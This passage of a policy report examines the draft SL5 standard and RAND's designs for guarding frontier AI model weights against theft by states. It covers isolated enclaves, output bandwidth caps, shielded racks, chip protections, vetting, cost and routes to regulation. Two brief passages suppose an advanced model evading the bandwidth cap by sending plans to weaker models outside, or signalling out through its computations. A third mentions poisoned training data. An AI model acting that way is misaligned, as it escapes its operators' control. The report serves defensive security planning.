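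The full standard will start from IL6, the Defense Department's level for Secret data. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, IL6 consists of FedRAMP High, the national security instruction CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's own additions. Where these layers conflict, the later one takes priority. A developer wouldn't need an IL6 authorisation, which developers generally couldn't get, but would have to apply most of these controls itself. The Task Force hasn't finished mapping IL6 to SL5, so the total number of requirements isn't yet known.

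Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because the draft forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. The company could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres, but it couldn't offer the protected one to the public over the internet.

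### What the draft adds

**Weight enclaves.** The protected network has no outside connections and can include several sites, even an office in San Francisco. Inside it, the machines that can read the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave is within one facility and has no direct network link to the others. This design goes further than the public rules for Secret data, as IL6 requires one closed enclave around a Secret cloud. Some classified programmes may isolate their most sensitive systems as strictly.

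**A hardware cap on outbound data.** The bandwidth limit described earlier sits at the enclave's edge. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model inside could stay under it by sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out. They also want developers to look for stolen data hidden in ordinary-looking output. The cap goes beyond ordinary classified practice, since no public rule for classified networks requires one.

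Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. NIST's high-impact baseline already requires approved software lists and signature checks. The draft extends the checks to every small program that an accelerator runs. It also addresses an attack in which an intruder chains together several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. One defence is to have the chip's firmware check the order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones that someone has checked. Neither is common practice in any cloud, and the Task Force doesn't yet know whether they would work for training.

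**Two encryptors from different makers** protect the links between sites. This roughly matches classified practice, since an NSA programme already lets agencies protect classified traffic with two layers of commercial encryption.

**Shielded racks.** Each rack that processes protected weights needs its own metal enclosure, as well as the shielding in the walls. The enclosure must reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This range includes the clock speeds of current accelerators, around 2 gigahertz. The shielding is meant to block eavesdroppers and to stop an advanced model from signalling to the outside by varying its computations. The NSA wrote this specification for shielded rooms, and ordinary classified sites don't have to apply it to every rack. Meeting it would be hard because an AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts,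 and every opening for power cables and cooling pipes can leak signals. The Task Force hasn't decided whether to relax the specification.

**Chips that shut out their host.** The draft wants the accelerator to control access to its own memory, without relying on the main processor as current Nvidia chips do:

1. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator blocks the host computer from the memory it is about to use.
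3. It decrypts the data and computes.
4. It encrypts the results before it lets the host read that memory again.

The chip must also resist someone who opens it while it is running. This requirement goes well beyond classified practice, because government clouds use much the same accelerators as commercial ones.

Two fully vetted people must be in the secure area at all times, and a fully vetted person must escort anyone else who enters. Two people, including at least one from the most trusted group, must also approve any use or movement of the weights. Governments apply two-person rules to nuclear weapons and some other sensitive work, but they don't require them around the clock in ordinary classified rooms. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for leave and training, so each secure area would need about ten.

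Under the draft, the company accredits its own secure rooms and vets its own staff, which falls short of classified practice. The Task Force lists whether self-accreditation would provide meaningful assurance as an open question. A developer under commercial pressure could easily approve a weak substitute for a difficult requirement, so an outside inspector seems necessary.

The draft also requires developers to isolate and screen all incoming data, because an attacker could hide harmful examples in training material. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available method works against sophisticated attackers. SL5 therefore looks easier to achieve against theft than against sabotage.

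### RAND's sealed building for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes a narrower design for buildings that only run already-trained models. They would have one-way links, strict internal partitions and software that rarely changes. RAND aims for SL5 and says developers could build such sites today with proven technology.

A question would enter over one link and the answer would leave over another. The incoming link can't carry anything out, so an attacker who sends malicious input can't get a reply through it. But the outgoing link has to carry answers, and a one-way device can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights, so the equipment that feeds the outgoing link has to control what it sends.

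RAND would check critical parts like this with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Proof is much more practical for a small gateway than for a whole cloud, so RAND wants the parts to have as few features as possible. A proof covers only what the specification describes. It wouldn't reveal that a factory had altered the chip, or that the chip leaked data through its power supply.

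*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and an outside consultant, explains the thinking behind a similar design. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. The resulting design had custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. It also had to tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

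That conclusion challenges the Task Force's draft, which mostly adds controls to an existing catalogue. The two approaches probably suit different jobs. A data centre used only to run trained models can do without most normal features, but researchers who train models need to change their code constantly.

RAND claims that these sites can be built today, a large change from 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach. The main reason is probably the narrower scope. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and recommends starting work on detailed design and prototypes. Most of the parts may exist, but a working site would be much better evidence that they can stop a state.

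Accelerators are the least certain part of the claim. Thiergart and colleagues say today's chips don't meet their requirements, while RAND relies on proven technology. Both could be right if RAND's partitions and entry restrictions keep attackers away from the chips, which would then need less protection of their own.

An inference site, like a classified cloud, protects only the copy of the model stored there, so a thief could still take the model from the site where it was trained.

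### Staff that a company can't clear

A private company can't grant security clearances or search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. The draft instead proposes a private version of the government's background questionnaire, which vetters would check against sources they may lawfully use. The company would also interview staff with the most access and screen them again every 13 months. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor them afterwards.

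Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation a private company can manage, and say it may not be enough.

A presidential memorandum issued in June 2026, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. But developers could lose some of their researchers under government vetting, since clearances normally require US citizenship. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from that month's executive order after companies objected.

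### Slower research, and training in one place

Without network links between enclaves, sites that train one model together might have to exchange updates on physical drives once a day. One round of reinforcement learning took about 22 minutes on the small Snowflake system described earlier. At that pace, more than 60 rounds would pass between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge. A developer might have to fit its largest training run into a single facility, limited to the power and chips available there.

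The Task Force would reconsider if someone showed that a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker. This is probably its most valuable open question to settle, because the answer affects where developers should build.

The ban on interactive coding would slow some researchers more than others. Those who don't need the weights could still experiment freely in the wider protected network, though without internet access. But anyone who trains a model or examines its internals would have to work inside an enclave and wait for each code change to be tested and signed. Much safety research depends on examining internals, so strict security could slow that research too.

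Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, also expects strong security to slow development. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. A company that did all this alone could fall behind a less careful rival.

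### Chips that take years to redesign

Designers have to include the missing protections in an accelerator before they send the final plans to the factory, because buyers can't add them afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers who wait will have no influence over that generation of chips. If the whole process takes three years, a feature that a chipmaker agreed to add in December 2026 would reach data centres at the end of 2029, just as the Task Force's target period ended.

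A single buyer can't easily persuade a chipmaker to devote chip area to defences that most customers don't want, because there are so few suppliers. Several large buyers asking for the same features would have a better chance, particularly Google and Amazon, which design their own accelerators and could decide for themselves whether to include them.

### What would it cost?

Neither Thiergart and colleagues nor RAND's summary of its inference design gives a cost estimate. For scale, Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on a government expansion of nearly 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt. If SL5 construction and equipment added 10% to that (an invented figure), a one-gigawatt site would cost nearly $4 billion more. Ten guards and custodians for one secure area, at $300,000 a year each, would add only $3 million a year.

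Lost time may well matter more than either. A developer whose research slowed by 20% would lose more than two months of progress a year, and a competitor might be only a few months behind.

### Building the option early

For now, the Task Force wants developers only to prepare the parts that take years, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's earlier description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave a range of three to six months.

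This makes the proposal much easier for companies to accept, because they can put off the most disruptive restrictions. The think tank IAPS adds that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Developers are now building so many data centres that each year of delay adds more that would have to be rebuilt.

But a developer would still have to pay for the secure building and the better chips in advance, and it might never switch them on. The switch could also come too late. If a site has run for two years with internet access and ordinary staff, a state may already have installed a hidden device or altered firmware. Replacing the equipment during the switch would reduce that risk but require a large supply of unused accelerators.

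The companies' own forecasts leave little time to develop SL5 protection. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. If either is right, the models that most need SL5 could exist before the protection does. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this likely unless developers change course.

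### Would companies accept it, and would it work?

Sceptics doubt that any company would adopt measures this strict. Complete isolation and tight control of suppliers would interfere with almost everything an AI developer does. When security specialists insist on such measures, managers often refuse, adopt something much weaker and describe it as equivalent.

The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 support this doubt. Faisal also cites Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that the companies' security spending doesn't match their statements about the dangers. The companies' staff have helped with the draft, which shows interest, but no developer is known to have committed to it.

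Other sceptics think SL5 would fail even if a company adopted it in full. A leading state that made the theft one of its few top priorities would have methods that no public standard lists and could keep trying for years. On this view, the only safe course is not to create a model so worth stealing.

This argument is harder to assess because only another leading state's agencies could realistically test a site against such an attacker, and they wouldn't publish the results. But the draft can be useful without making theft impossible. If it forced a state to spend years and risk several well-placed agents, the state might copy the model's methods instead, or attack a less careful developer. That would protect these weights, but it would do less for the world if several companies had similar models, which is a reason to apply the same rules to all of them.

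### Who could make it happen?

IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that AI data centres aren't on track to withstand advanced states. It attributes this partly to incentives. A company whose weights are stolen doesn't bear the damage to national security or to its competitors, so it tends to spend too little on protection. The study's evidence is expert judgement, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on how likely a theft is.

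The experts helped identify three neglected threats: signals that leak from hardware, tampering with equipment before installation, and the transfer of weights out of a site. IAPS suspects that current AI chips leak secrets through their power use and radio emissions, but outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. It made four recommendations to governments, with US agencies for each:

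- NIST should write a security standard for AI data centres in stages, starting with current best practice and working up to defences against states.
- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, should appoint two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and the other for physical supply chains.
- The Department of Homeland Security should make AI data centres report incidents, or set up a voluntary scheme for sharing them.
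- The Commerce Department should find out which components come from China and discourage companies from buying them there.

NIST has begun work on the standard. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the draft by Guo and Tomlinson carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft's recommendations are basic, so it is closer to the first stage that IAPS proposed than to SL5. An agreed standard would still help, because customers, insurers and legislators could refer to it.

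Government contracts could make a standard binding without a new law. Chambers' *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue* suggests that the June 2026 executive order could lead to expensive upgrades for contractors under the Defense Department's existing cybersecurity rules. But companies can turn these contracts down, and Anthropic gave up most of its Pentagon work over other terms.

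A law could set security requirements for every large developer. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires safeguards against theft of weights, tampering with them and unauthorised access to them. Nee does not describe any requirement that the safeguards stop a particular class of attacker, so a developer might comply with defences that stop only criminals. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes going further by making AI data centres an official critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for cyber and physical security.

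Several writers argue that the government has to do more than set rules. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares advanced AI developers to private nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules are far too weak for them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call the developers' security a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with developers. Mehta reports that Neuberger told the Financial Times the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

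In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped write RAND's original scale of security levels, proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible. The think tank IFP published the proposal, and its web version divides the work into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. For software, it proposes that the NSA and CISA give developers better techniques for finding flaws, because a leading developer's software can run to billions of lines of code.

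A government inference site of the kind RAND describes looks like the most promising first step. The government can give staff security clearances and doesn't need to serve the public, and the site would need far fewer chips than a training cluster. The government could also let its own hackers attack the site, which would be the best available test of RAND's claim. Such a site could show which of the expensive measures work before anyone imposes them on a whole industry.

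| Route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST standard | Initial draft with basic recommendations; comments closed in September; voluntary for private companies |
| Government contracts | Tighter rules possible under the June order; no known contract requires SL5 |
| State and European law | California's law and the EU's AI Act in force; the Illinois law starts on 1 January 2027; no known requirement for SL5 |
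| Critical infrastructure status | A proposal from the American Security Project |
| Government help with vetting | Authorised by NSPM-11 in June; no results announced |
| Government prototype | Recommended by RAND; no agency has publicly announced one |
| Voluntary adoption | Draft standard available; no developer has publicly committed to it |
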